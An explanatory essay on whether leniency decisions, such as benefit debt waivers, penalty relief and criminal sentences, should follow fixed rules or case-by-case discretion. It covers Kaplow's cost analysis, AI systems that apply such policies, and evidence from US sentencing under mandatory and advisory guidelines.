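# Rules or discretion when AI systems decide on leniency

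## Leniency, rules and discretion

Leniency means treating someone less severely than the applicable rule or the usual practice would. For example, a tax office might cancel a late-filing penalty, or a judge might pass a sentence below the usual range. Officials, shopkeepers and courts have long made such decisions, and AI systems now make some of them and draft or recommend others. Whoever sets up such a system must choose whether it applies a policy settled in advance or weighs each case as a whole. Lawyers and economists were arguing over this choice well before computers existed.

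### An overpaid benefit

Suppose that a benefits agency makes a clerical mistake and, over a year, pays a recipient $1,800 more than her entitlement. It later discovers the error, and an AI system must decide whether she has to repay. The agency could give the system either of two policies:

- Waive the debt if it is under $2,000 and the household's income is under $30,000 a year.
- Waive the debt if repayment would be unfair.

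The first is a rule and the second a standard, and each can give the wrong result. Suppose the recipient's household earns $30,400. She reported her income correctly every month, called to ask about the larger payments, was told by the agency that they were correct, and spent the money on rent. Under the rule she must repay because of $400 of income that has nothing to do with the mistake.

Suppose instead that her income is $22,000 and the standard is in force. She writes badly and dislikes official letters, so she answers the agency's notice in two lines, saying that she did not know and cannot pay. The decider sees nothing about the rent or the telephone call, concludes that repayment would be fair, and demands the money, although the rule would have cleared her debt at once.

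Real cases of this kind involve larger sums. CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* is about a recipient who had 30 days to repay before the US agency would halve her benefits. *Social Security billed her $11,681 for overpayments made when she was 13* (Arshad, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would end such claims.

Australia uses both a rule and a standard to decide which benefit debts to waive. According to Services Australia's *Improving how we support people with Centrelink debts* (2026), the agency, which pays the country's benefits, automatically waives any debt under $250 that it has raised since 20 March 2026. It can also waive a debt for "special circumstances" after looking at the person's whole situation, which may include homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness. The rule covers large numbers of debts. According to the Department of Social Services'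 *Changes to strengthen our social security system begin today*, the government would waive or never raise about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26.

### The main terms

A rule is a directive whose content is set before a case arises, and a standard is one whose content is set only when someone applies it. This distinction comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who used it in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) mainly to compare what rules and standards cost to write, follow and apply.

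A guideline sets an outcome or a range of outcomes for a type of case, such as "recover half of any overpayment that the agency caused". A mandatory guideline binds the decider except on narrow grounds, while an advisory one gives a starting point that the decider may move away from. A departure is a decision outside the guideline's outcome or range. Discretion is the decider's authority to choose among outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. Standards and advisory guidelines always leave some discretion.

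An exception is a decision not to apply a rule to a case its words cover. If the agency's rule reads "waive debts under $2,000, unless the recipient committed fraud", a clerk who refuses a fraudster is applying the rule. A clerk who waives the debt of the woman on $30,400 is making an exception.

Forgiving a debt means giving up the claim to it for good. Australian law distinguishes this from a write-off, in which the agency stops pursuing the money for a time and may start again when the debtor's finances improve. Between people, forgiveness usually also means letting go of resentment, but an agency or a computer program can forgive a debt without anyone feeling anything about it.

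The choice between rules and discretion is separate from the choice between strict and lenient treatment, although people often confuse the two. Australia's automatic waiver, for example, is lenient and involves no discretion, and an official with wide discretion may refuse every request.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Rules pick out cases by features that are easy to check, such as the size of a debt, but these features match the rule's purpose only roughly. A rule is under-inclusive when it leaves out cases it should cover, given its purpose, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover. If the agency adopted its two limits to spare people from unfair demands, the rule is under-inclusive because it leaves out the woman on $30,400. It is also over-inclusive because it clears the debt of a retired man with an income of $25,000 and large savings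 who noticed the extra money and kept quiet.

Whether a rule hurts the person concerned by covering too much or too little depends on what the rule does. A waiver rule that covers too much is too generous. A rule that imposes a burden, such as "no refund after 30 days", is too harsh when it covers too much, and that is when people usually ask for an exception.

A worked example in the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Waiver Tolerance for Overpayments $2,000 or Less* (2025) shows how such a mismatch arises. Staff of the US agency waive overpayments of up to $2,000 for recipients who ask and were not at fault. The agency based the limit on the average cost of handling a case and applies it to the original debt. Bryce, the recipient in the example, owed $4,500, repaid $2,600 and can no longer afford the remaining $1,900. The rule does not cover Bryce, though it would cover someone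 who owed $1,900 from the start and had repaid nothing.

If the purpose is to avoid spending more on collection than it brings in, the two debts look much the same. There may still be a good reason for not counting the remaining balance, since debtors could otherwise pay down to $2,000 and ask the agency to drop the rest. Bryce's request then goes to a full review, so Bryce loses the shortcut but not necessarily the waiver.

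A standard like "unfair" has no such mismatch on paper, because the word names the purpose itself. Errors arise when people apply it, because they lack facts or understand fairness differently. *Special circumstances debt waivers*, Services Australia's instructions for its staff, acknowledges that one person or tribunal may consider circumstances special when another does not.

### A scale with many positions

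Few real policies are purely rules or purely discretion. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treated the difference as one of degree, with a law becoming more rule-like the more guidance it gives in advance, for example through a partial list or a set of criteria. That guidance can also come from outside the law's wording. If a law bans the release of "hazardous" substances and everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost as if it included the study's list.

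US overpayment policy has examples from the middle of the scale. One ground for a waiver is that recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", which is a very open phrase. The Social Security Administration's *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024) narrows it considerably. A recipient who signed a more expensive lease because she expected the benefit may qualify, but one who put down a deposit on an expensive holiday does not. The manual also lists eight situations in which staff must treat recovery as inequitable without further argument. One covers adults whom the agency overpaid as children while someone else managed their benefits, which is close to the situation in Arshad's article. Under the Social Security Administration's *Waiver Basics* (2026), however, staff make no waiver decision until somebody asks for one.

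Australia's policy on waiving debts is closer to discretion than to fixed rules. The Department of Social Services' *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances* cites a 1984 tribunal ruling that "special circumstances" cannot be exhaustively defined. Under this policy, decision-makers are to consider all of the person's circumstances, and they may waive the whole debt or only part of it, such as 20% or 50%. But they can never waive a debt because of financial hardship alone, which is a fixed rule within an otherwise flexible standard.

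Rules can also be complex. Kaplow separated the question of when a law gets its content from that of how many distinctions it draws, and pointed out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax someone ought to pay. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed to Defeat the Purpose (Ability to Repay)* (2024) sets out a moderately complex waiver rule for people who were not at fault. Staff first check whether anyone in the household receives one of five kinds of means-tested assistance. If nobody does, they check the recipient's savings and other resources against a limit, then compare twelve times the household's monthly income with 150% of the federal poverty level for a household of that size, using separate figures for Alaska and Hawaii. In 2024 the threshold for a person living alone in the other 48 states was $22,590, so a man living alone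 there on a pension of $1,100 a month ($13,200 a year) would get a waiver if his resources were within the limit.

A rule with all these branches is still a rule, since two clerks with the same facts should reach the same answer. The manual even tells staff not to look at the household's expenses. A standard can be applied crudely. A tired official who asks only whether the debtor sounds honest is still applying the standard "waive if unfair".

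### Where the policy sits in an AI system

The oldest way to automate a leniency policy is to write it into program code as thresholds. In summer 2026, the US tax agency, the IRS, was due to begin automatically exempting qualifying taxpayers from penalties they previously had to ask it to waive. Taxpayers who do not qualify can still request relief for "reasonable cause", and the agency reviews those requests. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who speaks for taxpayers inside the IRS, welcomed the change in *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* and urged the agency to preserve reasonable-cause relief.

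Code of this kind gives the same output for the same input, and anyone with access to it can read the threshold. But the code cannot respond to a fact that the database has no field for, such as the telephone call the overpaid recipient made.

An operator can also put a plain-language policy in the instructions of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The model reads the policy together with the case. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested models this way in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. In one scenario, the model acts for a shirt company that accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. In another, a family applying for welfare earns one dollar more than the limit. The models usually refused where most people would have made an exception. A written policy can contain a rule, as in these scenarios,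 or a standard such as "refund when it would be unfair not to", and the model has to interpret either.

The third place is a disposition that the model acquires in training, when developers adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine its output. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained some models further on people's decisions about exceptions and the reasons they gave. These models then decided more like people, even in scenarios unlike the training examples. The policy such a model has learned isn't written down, so an agency that wants to know it has to test the model on cases. A model can also pick up a lenient or strict tendency as a side effect of training for something else.

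One system can combine all of these. For the overpaid benefit, code might waive every debt under $250. A language model might then judge the larger debts under written instructions to waive repayment where it would be unfair. The instructions do not define "unfair", so its meaning comes from the model's training. An agency that writes a standard into the instructions in effect leaves part of its policy to the company that trained the model.

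### Holistic discretion in a language model

A human official with holistic discretion judges all the circumstances together, without a formula that gives each a set weight. In a language model, holistic discretion means more specifically that the model reads the policy, the case file and the recipient's letters as a single text, and computes a reply that any part of that text can affect. Nobody has written down how much the telephone call should count against $400 of excess income.

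The "whole case" is then only what the text contains, so the call matters only if someone recorded it. Both the facts in a letter and its phrasing can change the outcome. The model can give reasons for its decision, but these are more text from the same process, not a log of the computation, and they may omit the factor that decided the outcome.

For the recipient, "waive if unfair" remains a standard in Kaplow's sense when a model applies it. Kaplow's test is how much of the content the people concerned understand beforehand, and nobody can work out the answer by reading the model's weights. The instruction does resemble a rule in that the answer exists in advance, since the developer set the weights before the case arose and a model that runs without random variation should return the same answer whenever it receives the same file. It would move closer to a rule for the recipient if the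 agency published enough past decisions for her to foresee the result, or let her try the model on her own facts.

### Where AI systems decide or advise

Public benefits offer the clearest current examples, though they mostly concern eligibility rather than debt forgiveness. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department's new system decides some matters automatically, while staff concentrate on cases that call for judgement.

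In Nevada, by contrast, a referee hears each appeal over unemployment benefits. A Google-run tool then reviews the record, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the human check adds 10 to 30 more. The contract required nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct in the judgment of state workers.

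Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which the state's employment department wrote for an award, credited the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75%. That figure deserves caution because The Nevada Independent later found the department still testing the tool on old appeals, after errors that included references to the wrong law. The department has since put the tool into use, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent. The referee formally keeps full authority, but Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers may trust the drafts too much, which would give the tool more influence over decisions than its formal role suggests.

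Companies face the same choice when customers ask for refunds, though less is at stake in each case. The torn shirt is a test scenario, but any company that lets a language model handle returns must decide how the model should respond to such a request.

In courts, the argument is over whether judges should rely on algorithms at all. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, treat this as a version of the older dispute between rules and standards, and ask how holistic human discretion is to begin with. They studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring a cash bond. For each magistrate, they set aside the decisions that no good simple model could predict, which were between 2% and 33% of the total. A short decision tree, using facts such as age and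 pending cases, then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The trees differed from one magistrate to the next. In a sample of the decisions they had set aside, the researchers found errors in the records, charges from outside the county, and case details that the magistrate had mentioned but that were not in the database.

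## The costs of settling a leniency policy in advance

Someone has to work out what a leniency policy means for each kind of case. In his 1992 article, Kaplow treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to do that work and who pays for it.

An agency that writes a waiver rule does most of the work before publishing it, because it has to study past overpayments, pick the features that matter and set the limits. An agency that writes "waive if repayment would be unfair" can publish its policy with little preparation, but recipients have to guess what "unfair" will mean for them, and officials have to work it out again whenever someone applies. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, described the costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded.

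The agency pays to write a rule once, however many people it covers, while the savings recur with every case. Kaplow therefore concluded that rules are better for frequent, similar cases and standards are better for rare or highly varied ones. In one of his examples, many small dry cleaners and garages dispose of the same few fluids, and hardly any of them could work out the environmental effects alone, so a regulator does better to specify the permitted methods in advance. For a substance that almost nobody uses, the regulator might pay for a study and never need it.

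Frequency here means how often people face the situation, which may be far more often than officials see a dispute about it. If thousands of people read a waiver rule, see correctly that they do not qualify and make other plans, the rule has saved them and the agency a good deal of work, though none of them appears in the agency's statistics. Korobkin added that predictable outcomes should reduce the number of disputes that go to a hearing, because people mostly bear the cost of a hearing when the two sides expect different results.

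### Timing and complexity

The common complaint that rules are crude usually rests on comparing a simple rule with an idealised, very thorough standard. For example, the waiver rule for overpaid benefits depends on two numbers, whereas an official who applies a standard may consider everything. Kaplow shows this by separating timing from complexity, which weakens the complaint.

The agency could make its rule less crude by clearing the debt of anyone whom its staff had told that the payments were correct, including the woman on $30,400. It could also waive part of the debt for households slightly over the income limit. Each refinement takes work to draft and check. Under a standard, officials who take the same facts into account still have to do this work, but later and one case at a time.

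Officials who have discretion often don't weigh each case fully. Kaplow pointed out that the belief that standards are more subtle than rules assumes adjudicators will spend almost without limit on each case. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies. The Houston-area bail magistrates fit this pattern, since small decision trees reproduced most of their decisions. Manchanda and colleagues also cite earlier research on bail in the United Kingdom, which found that judges relied on a few cues in a consistent order.

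If a decision depends on a dozen factors in a way that nobody can predict, people will behave much as they would under a cruder policy. Detailed rules, though, can be less of a burden than their length suggests. Kaplow gave the example of complicated rules about which routes hazardous cargo may take. Most drivers never carry such cargo and can ignore the rules, while those who carry it regularly will find them worth learning.

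That argument is weaker for leniency than for transport. It assumes that the people with the most at stake can learn the details, but a hardship policy exists partly for people who find this difficult. A recipient who writes badly and dislikes official letters may never find the paragraph that covers her, even with a month's rent at stake.

Language models affect one part of Kaplow's reasoning. Having a model read a forty-page file costs little more than having it read a form, so the assumption of almost unlimited attention is less far-fetched than it was in 1992. But finding facts that are missing from the file is still expensive.

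### The break-even point

Simple arithmetic captures the main trade-off. Let F be the cost of designing a policy and c the average cost of handling a case, including the applicant's time. Let e be the average cost of errors per case, which is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it does. Applying the policy to N cases then costs F + N(c + e). A rule usually has a higher F than a standard and a lower c, and it is cheaper overall when

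N > (F_rule − F_standard) / [(c_standard + e_standard) − (c_rule + e_rule)]

provided that the denominator is positive. The denominator is the amount that the rule saves on each case. If it is zero or negative, the rule never earns back its extra design cost.

Some invented figures for the overpaid benefit show how the costs compare. Designing the rule costs $60,000 and designing the standard costs $5,000. A clerk can check the rule's two limits for $1, while an official needs $20 worth of time to judge fairness under the standard. Errors cost an average of $9 per case under the rule and $4 under the standard. If the average error does $200 of harm, 4.5% of decisions are wrong under the rule and 2% under the standard. The rule produces more than twice as many mistakes, but handling each case costs $19 less, so it saves $14 per case overall. That saving recovers the extra $55,000 in design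 costs after 55,000 / 14, or about 3,930 cases, and the rule is cheaper above that number.

Suppose an AI system takes over the work and cuts the handling cost to 10 cents per case under the rule and 50 cents under the standard, while making the same errors as before. Including the cost of errors, a case then costs $9.10 under the rule and $4.50 under the standard. The denominator is now negative, so the standard is cheaper at every volume.

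The result depends on the model judging fairness as well as the official did. If 6% of its decisions under the standard are wrong, its errors cost $12 per case and the total cost is $12.50 per case. The rule then saves $3.40 per case and is again cheaper above about 16,200 cases. The table compares the totals for 20,000 cases.

| Policy and decider | Design | Handling per case | Errors per case | Total for 20,000 cases |
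|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, staff | $60,000 | $1.00 | $9 | $260,000 |
| Standard, staff | $5,000 | $20.00 | $4 | $485,000 |
| Rule, AI | $60,000 | $0.10 | $9 | $242,000 |
| Standard, AI as accurate as staff | $5,000 | $0.50 | $4 | $95,000 |
| Standard, AI less accurate | $5,000 | $0.50 | $12 | $255,000 |

When people did the work, the rule's advantage came from a $19 difference in handling costs. AI has reduced that difference to 40 cents, so the choice now depends almost entirely on errors. With these figures, the rule can be cheaper at some volume only if errors under the standard cost more than $8.60 per case. To choose well, an agency therefore has to find out how often the model gets such cases wrong, which experiments with models have begun to measure.

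AI may also lower the cost of designing a rule. Kaplow described a precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, since a court that explains its decision settles later cases too. The main reason to wait for precedents is to learn from cases as they arrive, but he noted that courts often set them knowing little more than anyone knew at the start. An agency could instead run a language model on several thousand old files under the standard, have staff check the results, and turn the patterns they approve into a rule before the first new case arrives. If this cut the rule's design cost to $20,000, the last break-even point would fall from about 16,200 cases to about 4,400.

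A large caseload also justifies spending more on designing the rule. At Australia's volume of about 1.2 million debts a year, a refinement that reduced the cost of errors by 10 cents per debt would save about $120,000 a year, twice the design budget in the example.

However, N counts only the cases that one rule can cover. Suppose 10,000 overpayments handled by staff fall into ten very different kinds, each needing its own $60,000 rule. The ten rules would cost $595,000 more to design than a single standard and save only $140,000 in handling and errors. Korobkin made the same point about changes over time. If the right answer to identical cases shifts quickly, as it might when rents rise sharply after an agency has fixed its income limit, the agency must keep paying to revise a rule but can leave the wording of a standard as it is.

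### Facts that only the applicant knows

In his comparison, Kaplow assumes that officials can discover the relevant facts by spending resources. But often only the person concerned knows how much a demand would hurt. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modeled this problem mathematically, with banks as the main example.

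A regulator wants banks to hold more capital as a cushion against losses, because a bank's failure also harms others. Each bank knows how expensive extra capital would be for it, but the regulator does not, and it must set one requirement for all of them. If it sets a rule in advance, it has to guess at the banks' costs. If it announces only that banks must "take due care", it can learn something about their costs from their early choices before it sets the exact requirement. However, banks that guess the requirement wrong must then pay to change course.

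In one of the paper's numerical examples, extra capital at a bank is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1. Changing course later costs 0.05. The regulator considers every possible share of low-cost banks equally likely. Requiring extra capital from every bank would lose 0.05 per bank on average, so the best rule is to require none, for a gain of zero.

Under the standard, low-cost banks raise their capital early and high-cost banks wait, partly because each bank treats its own costs as evidence of other banks' costs. If more than 55% of banks raise capital early, the regulator imposes the requirement on all of them. The average gain is 0.076 per bank after subtracting the cost of changing course.

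This advantage shrinks when the regulator knows more to begin with. If it believes the share of low-cost banks is probably close to half, the gain from the standard falls to 0.046. The advantage disappears when changing course costs a bank more than the 0.1 that low-cost banks pay for extra capital. All the banks then make the same first move, and the regulator learns nothing from watching them.

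A single large bank creates another difficulty because it knows that its own conduct will determine the requirement. If changing course is expensive enough, the bank can leave its capital low, knowing that the regulator will not find it worthwhile to force a change afterwards. A rule announced in advance prevents this, provided the regulator would enforce it. In the paper, the standard can still do better than a rule against a strategic bank when the cost of changing course is intermediate, because a bank with high costs can reveal them by scaling back.

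Someone asking for leniency is more like the large bank than the many small ones, because the decision depends on her own case. Repaying $1,800 is much harder for a recipient who has spent the money than for one who set it aside. An official who considers only what would be fair now will therefore tend to waive the spender's repayment, which gives anyone who foresees this a reason to spend the money.

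Conduct can still provide honest information. The woman who telephoned to ask about her larger payments gave good evidence that she was not trying to keep money she knew was not hers, partly because she had no idea the call might help her later. Once recipients learn that such calls count in their favour, the calls become weaker evidence, and the same is true of what people write in their applications.

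### Reliance and notice

Kaplow described the same incentive on a larger scale. Governments that regularly help the victims of natural disasters encourage people to build on flood plains. He suggested restricting construction in risky areas or making owners buy insurance priced to reflect the risk, which would also reduce the pressure for relief after a flood.

A published leniency policy can invite this kind of reliance only if people can act on it beforehand. Nobody arranges for an agency to make a clerical error, but a recipient who is overpaid by $150 a month can choose whether to report it after the first payment. If she knows that the agency waives debts under $2,000 for households with her income, she can keep quiet for 13 months and owe $1,950, still under the limit.

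The agency could refuse to waive the debts of people who knew about the mistake, as the US rules do by requiring that the recipient was not at fault. That would remove much of the incentive, but somebody would have to judge what each recipient knew. Kaplow accepted that some vagueness in the law may be useful where fraud is the main worry, as with tax evasion, because knowing the exact limit helps people stay just inside it.

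Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, reached a related conclusion about laws that a state lacks the capacity to enforce. When the state fails to enforce a rule, people can tell fairly clearly that they can break it, but a failure to enforce a standard is harder to interpret, and the uncertainty may keep them complying. By the same reasoning, if an agency quietly stops pursuing debts below a fixed amount, people will probably learn the amount.

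Some reliance on a leniency policy is desirable. Someone who receives money in good faith should be able to spend it on rent without keeping a year's payments in reserve, and a clear waiver rule lets her do so. A shop that announces that it will accept late returns after a hospital stay loses little, because nobody would go into hospital to have a late return accepted. Publishing a policy is safest when people would not deliberately create the grounds for leniency and cannot easily fake them.

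A vague policy also has drawbacks, and they often fall on the people it is meant to help. Kaplow reasoned that when it is too expensive to find out what the law is, people with little to gain from an activity give it up even though it may be legal, while people with much to gain take the risk. Requests for leniency probably follow a similar pattern. A recipient with a $300 debt may not give up a day's wages to gather papers for a waiver, even if she would have received it. If staff consider waivers only on request, she gets nothing, while a more confident debtor with a weaker case applies anyway.

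A decision-maker who often makes unexpected exceptions to a clear rule can leave people unable to tell in advance what it allows. Korobkin illustrated this with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The limit still works as a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who was taking a sick friend to hospital. But if they often excuse speeding for unpredictable reasons, drivers no longer know how fast they may go, and the rule has become a standard.

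A standard can be easier to predict than a complicated rule. Korobkin's example is a manufacturer that wants to dispose of a by-product. The company may need to study health risks and the cost of alternatives if the law requires whatever is reasonable, but it needs hardly any research if the law requires what others in the trade do. Customers can predict similarly well how "Refund when it would be unfair not to" will be applied, as long as the decider shares the ordinary sense of what is unfair. A language model that is stricter than most people, as models were in the experiment with the torn shirt, is somewhat harder for customers to predict, even if it decides every case consistently.

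Advance notice matters less when nobody can act on it. Kaplow remarked that his analysis changes for decisions about future matters, such as eligibility for benefits, because the decision comes before its effects in any case. A waiver is partly such a decision because it determines what the recipient can afford next month, though it also concerns money she has already received. For someone who has already spent the money, a quick answer may be more useful than a policy she could have read a year earlier.

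### A directive for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that lawmakers might not have to choose between rules and standards if machines can predict outcomes with little effort. Lawmakers would set a goal, which could be complex, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every possible scenario. A person facing a decision would receive the command that fits her circumstances. Casey and Niblett call such a command a micro-directive and expect it to combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

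In the overpayment case, the recipient might get a message on the day of the first mistaken payment telling her to set $150 aside. If the system predicted that recovering the money from her would be unfair, the message might tell her that she could spend it. In the formula, F stays low because a machine writes the commands. Each case costs almost nothing to handle, and errors are rare because each command takes the details of the case into account. The recipient also knows before she acts whether she can spend the money. In Kaplow's terms, this system of commands is an extremely complex rule.

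Telling a recipient in advance that she may keep the extra $150 also in effect raises her benefit, and it gives her no reason to report the mistake. To avoid this, the system would have to predict how she would respond to the message as well as judge what would be fair.

A machine can translate a goal only after lawmakers have settled it, and they often choose a word like "unfair" because they have not. No amount of computing power can determine the right way to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful waivers. Suppose that under the standard, the less accurate AI system in the table makes $12 in errors, with $3 from wrongly refusing people and $9 from wrongly letting them off, while the figures under the rule are $8 and $1. Someone who considers wrongful waivers only half as serious as these figures assume would count the errors as $7.50 under the standard and $8.50 under the rule. The standard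 would then be cheaper at every volume, even though the system's decisions had not changed.

Experienced officials applying the same law may differ sharply over such weights. Manchanda and colleagues estimated that two of the magistrates they studied would disagree in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. A system trained on both magistrates' decisions would have to follow one of them or adopt a compromise that neither had chosen.

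The catalogue also needs adequate data, and the bail records had gaps and errors. Even a pattern in the data can be hard to interpret. Some magistrates seemed inclined to release people whom the immigration authorities also wanted to hold. After reading the case documents, the researchers concluded that the magistrates probably expected those authorities to deal with the defendant. A system that had learned only the pattern might keep recommending release after the authorities had dropped their claim.

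In Kotowski and colleagues' model, some information emerges only from what people do while the requirement is still open, so better record-keeping would not supply it. A command issued before they act cannot use that information unless the system can get the same facts elsewhere, for example from bank records, which many people would not want it to read.

A further premise is that lawmakers can state the purpose of leniency in advance. The Australian tribunal that declined to define "special circumstances" exhaustively thought this was impossible for debt waivers. A prediction system might do without a definition by learning from thousands of past decisions, but those decisions reflect the situations that officials had already met. When a new kind of hardship appears, the system will still produce a command, although nobody has yet considered what the policy's purpose requires.

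Advance directives can still be useful. Kaplow observed that legislators and agencies often revise tax and environmental rules, and that these rules change no more slowly than the way courts apply the open-ended law of negligence. An agency could amend its directives in the same way, as long as someone watches for cases they were not designed for.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. It argues that lawmakers should use standards more, because standards let the law develop as courts apply it to new facts, and their main disadvantage, uncertainty, shrinks as computers get better at searching and predicting the law. Casey and Niblett's catalogue seems the more realistic prospect for late tax returns, which are numerous and much alike. In hardship cases, the unusual case is often the one that most needs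 attention, so better prediction gives an agency a stronger reason to keep the standard and help people foresee how it will apply to them.

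## Differences between judges under mandatory and advisory guidelines

Since the 1970s, US federal judges have sentenced people first with wide discretion, then under mandatory guidelines, and now under advisory ones. Most federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can estimate how much a sentence depended on the judge under each system. These studies use many thousands of real decisions, whereas the cost comparison for overpaid benefits used invented error rates. But they measure how much judges differ, not whether their sentences are right.

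### Sentencing before 1987

For most of the twentieth century, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum for the crime, and appeal courts rarely intervened. The system was based on the idea that prison should reform offenders, so judges and parole boards needed freedom to fit each sentence to the person.

By the 1970s that idea had lost support, and critics objected that similar offenders were getting very different sentences. One critic, the New York federal judge Marvin Frankel, helped to organise an experiment that Partridge and Eldridge reported in 1974. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes how the organisers sent identical case reports to 50 federal judges in and around New York and asked each to choose a sentence. In one case, the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the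 most lenient chose 3 years. The disagreement ran through the whole group, so a few eccentric judges could not account for it. Experienced judges agreed with their colleagues no more closely than newer judges did.

The experiment had weaknesses. The judges answered by post, without seeing a defendant or hearing from lawyers, and they may have taken less care than they would in court. The organisers also gave no instructions about parole, so one judge might have written "ten years" expecting the prisoner to serve four, while another wrote the time he wanted the prisoner to serve. A later reanalysis attributed much of the apparent disagreement to these differing assumptions about parole.

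Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, whose main sponsors were the liberal Democrat Edward Kennedy and the conservative Republican Strom Thurmond. Liberals and conservatives both wanted more equal treatment, and conservatives also thought that many judges were too lenient. The Act abolished parole and created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would bind judges. The guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987.

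### How a judge calculates a range

The guidelines centre on a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, explains how a judge uses it. To find the row, the judge starts with the crime's base level, such as 4 for trespass or 32 for kidnapping, then adds levels for aggravating facts, such as the use of a gun, and subtracts levels for mitigating ones, such as a minor role or acceptance of responsibility. To find the column, the judge adds up points for earlier sentences, with three for each prison term of more than 13 months and two for each shorter term of at least 60 days.

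The box where the row and column meet gives a range in months. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater, so a range that starts at 63 months ends at 78. Under the mandatory system, the judge normally had to choose a sentence within that range, even if the statute for the crime allowed anything from probation to 20 years.

A judge could lawfully sentence below the guideline range in two ways. If the defendant had helped the authorities to prosecute someone else, the prosecutor could file a "substantial assistance" motion. This allowed the judge to go below the range and even below a mandatory minimum, the lowest sentence Congress has set for a crime. Without such a motion, the judge had to identify something that the Commission had not adequately considered and explain why it made the case unusual. Both kinds of decision were called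 "departures" in the guidelines.

The Commission expected departures for unusual circumstances to be rare, but by the mid-1990s judges were making them in 10–12% of cases, a few of them upwards. Judges were also reducing sentences for substantial assistance in nearly 20% of cases. The mandatory guidelines were therefore a very detailed rule with a standard attached, and judges used the standard fairly often. In 2003 Congress tried to stop this with the PROTECT Act, which required appeal courts to examine departures afresh instead of deferring to the sentencing judge.

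### Booker, Gall and Kimbrough

In *United States v. Booker*, decided on 12 January 2005, the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. They required judges to move to a higher sentencing range based on facts that no jury had considered, such as a larger loss from a fraud. The Court could have required juries to decide such facts, but instead it made the guidelines advisory. The decision did not depend on any finding that judges with more discretion pass better sentences.

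Judges must still calculate the range. They then consider factors that Congress listed in the sentencing statute, including the nature of the crime, the defendant's history and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities. The sentence must be sufficient, but no greater than necessary, to serve the purposes of punishment. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range on these grounds a "variance", to distinguish it from a departure under the guidelines' own provisions.

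Judges' freedom depended on how strictly appeal courts reviewed their sentences, which the Supreme Court settled in 2007. *Rita v. United States* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. *Gall v. United States*, in December, barred them from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable and required them to give the judge's reasons due weight. *Kimbrough v. United States*, decided at the same time, let judges leave the range solely because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, in that case its much harsher treatment of crack than of powder cocaine. Yang calculates that the share of sentencing appeals ending in a reversal or a new hearing fell from 36% in 2006 to 26% in 2008.

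### Separating the judge from the case

A judge whose sentences are longer than a colleague's may just have had more violent defendants. Random assignment of cases to judges deals with this problem. Some court clerks used to draw judges' names from a deck of cards shuffled in the dark, and many courts later switched to software. With enough cases, every judge in a courthouse gets roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges.

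Suppose two judges in one courthouse have each sentenced 100 people, and their average sentences are 40 and 52 months. The gap is 12 months, or 26% of the overall average of 46. But individual sentences range from no prison to several decades, and a few very serious cases can shift a judge's average. If the standard deviation of individual sentences is 60 months, close to the figures in Anderson and colleagues' data, each average has a standard error of 60/√100 = 6 months. The standard error of the gap is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 months.

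Two judges with identical sentencing habits would then show a gap of at least 12 months about 16% of the time, because one of them happened to be assigned more serious cases. If each judge had sentenced 900 people, the standard error of the gap would be 2.8 months, and a gap of 12 months would almost never occur by chance.

Adding more courthouses does not remove the error. Researchers count the size of each gap regardless of which judge is harsher, so chance differences cannot cancel out. Across many pairs of identical judges with 100 cases each, the average measured gap would be 6.8 months, although the true gap is zero. If the true gap were 12 months, the average measured gap would be about 12.6. A reform that made these judges identical would seem to reduce the gap by about 5.8 months, roughly half the real reduction of 12.

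To separate differences between judges from variation within each judge's caseload, Anderson and colleagues estimated both in one statistical model. A simpler method put the typical difference between two judges in 1986–87 at about 31% of the average sentence, while their model put it at 17%.

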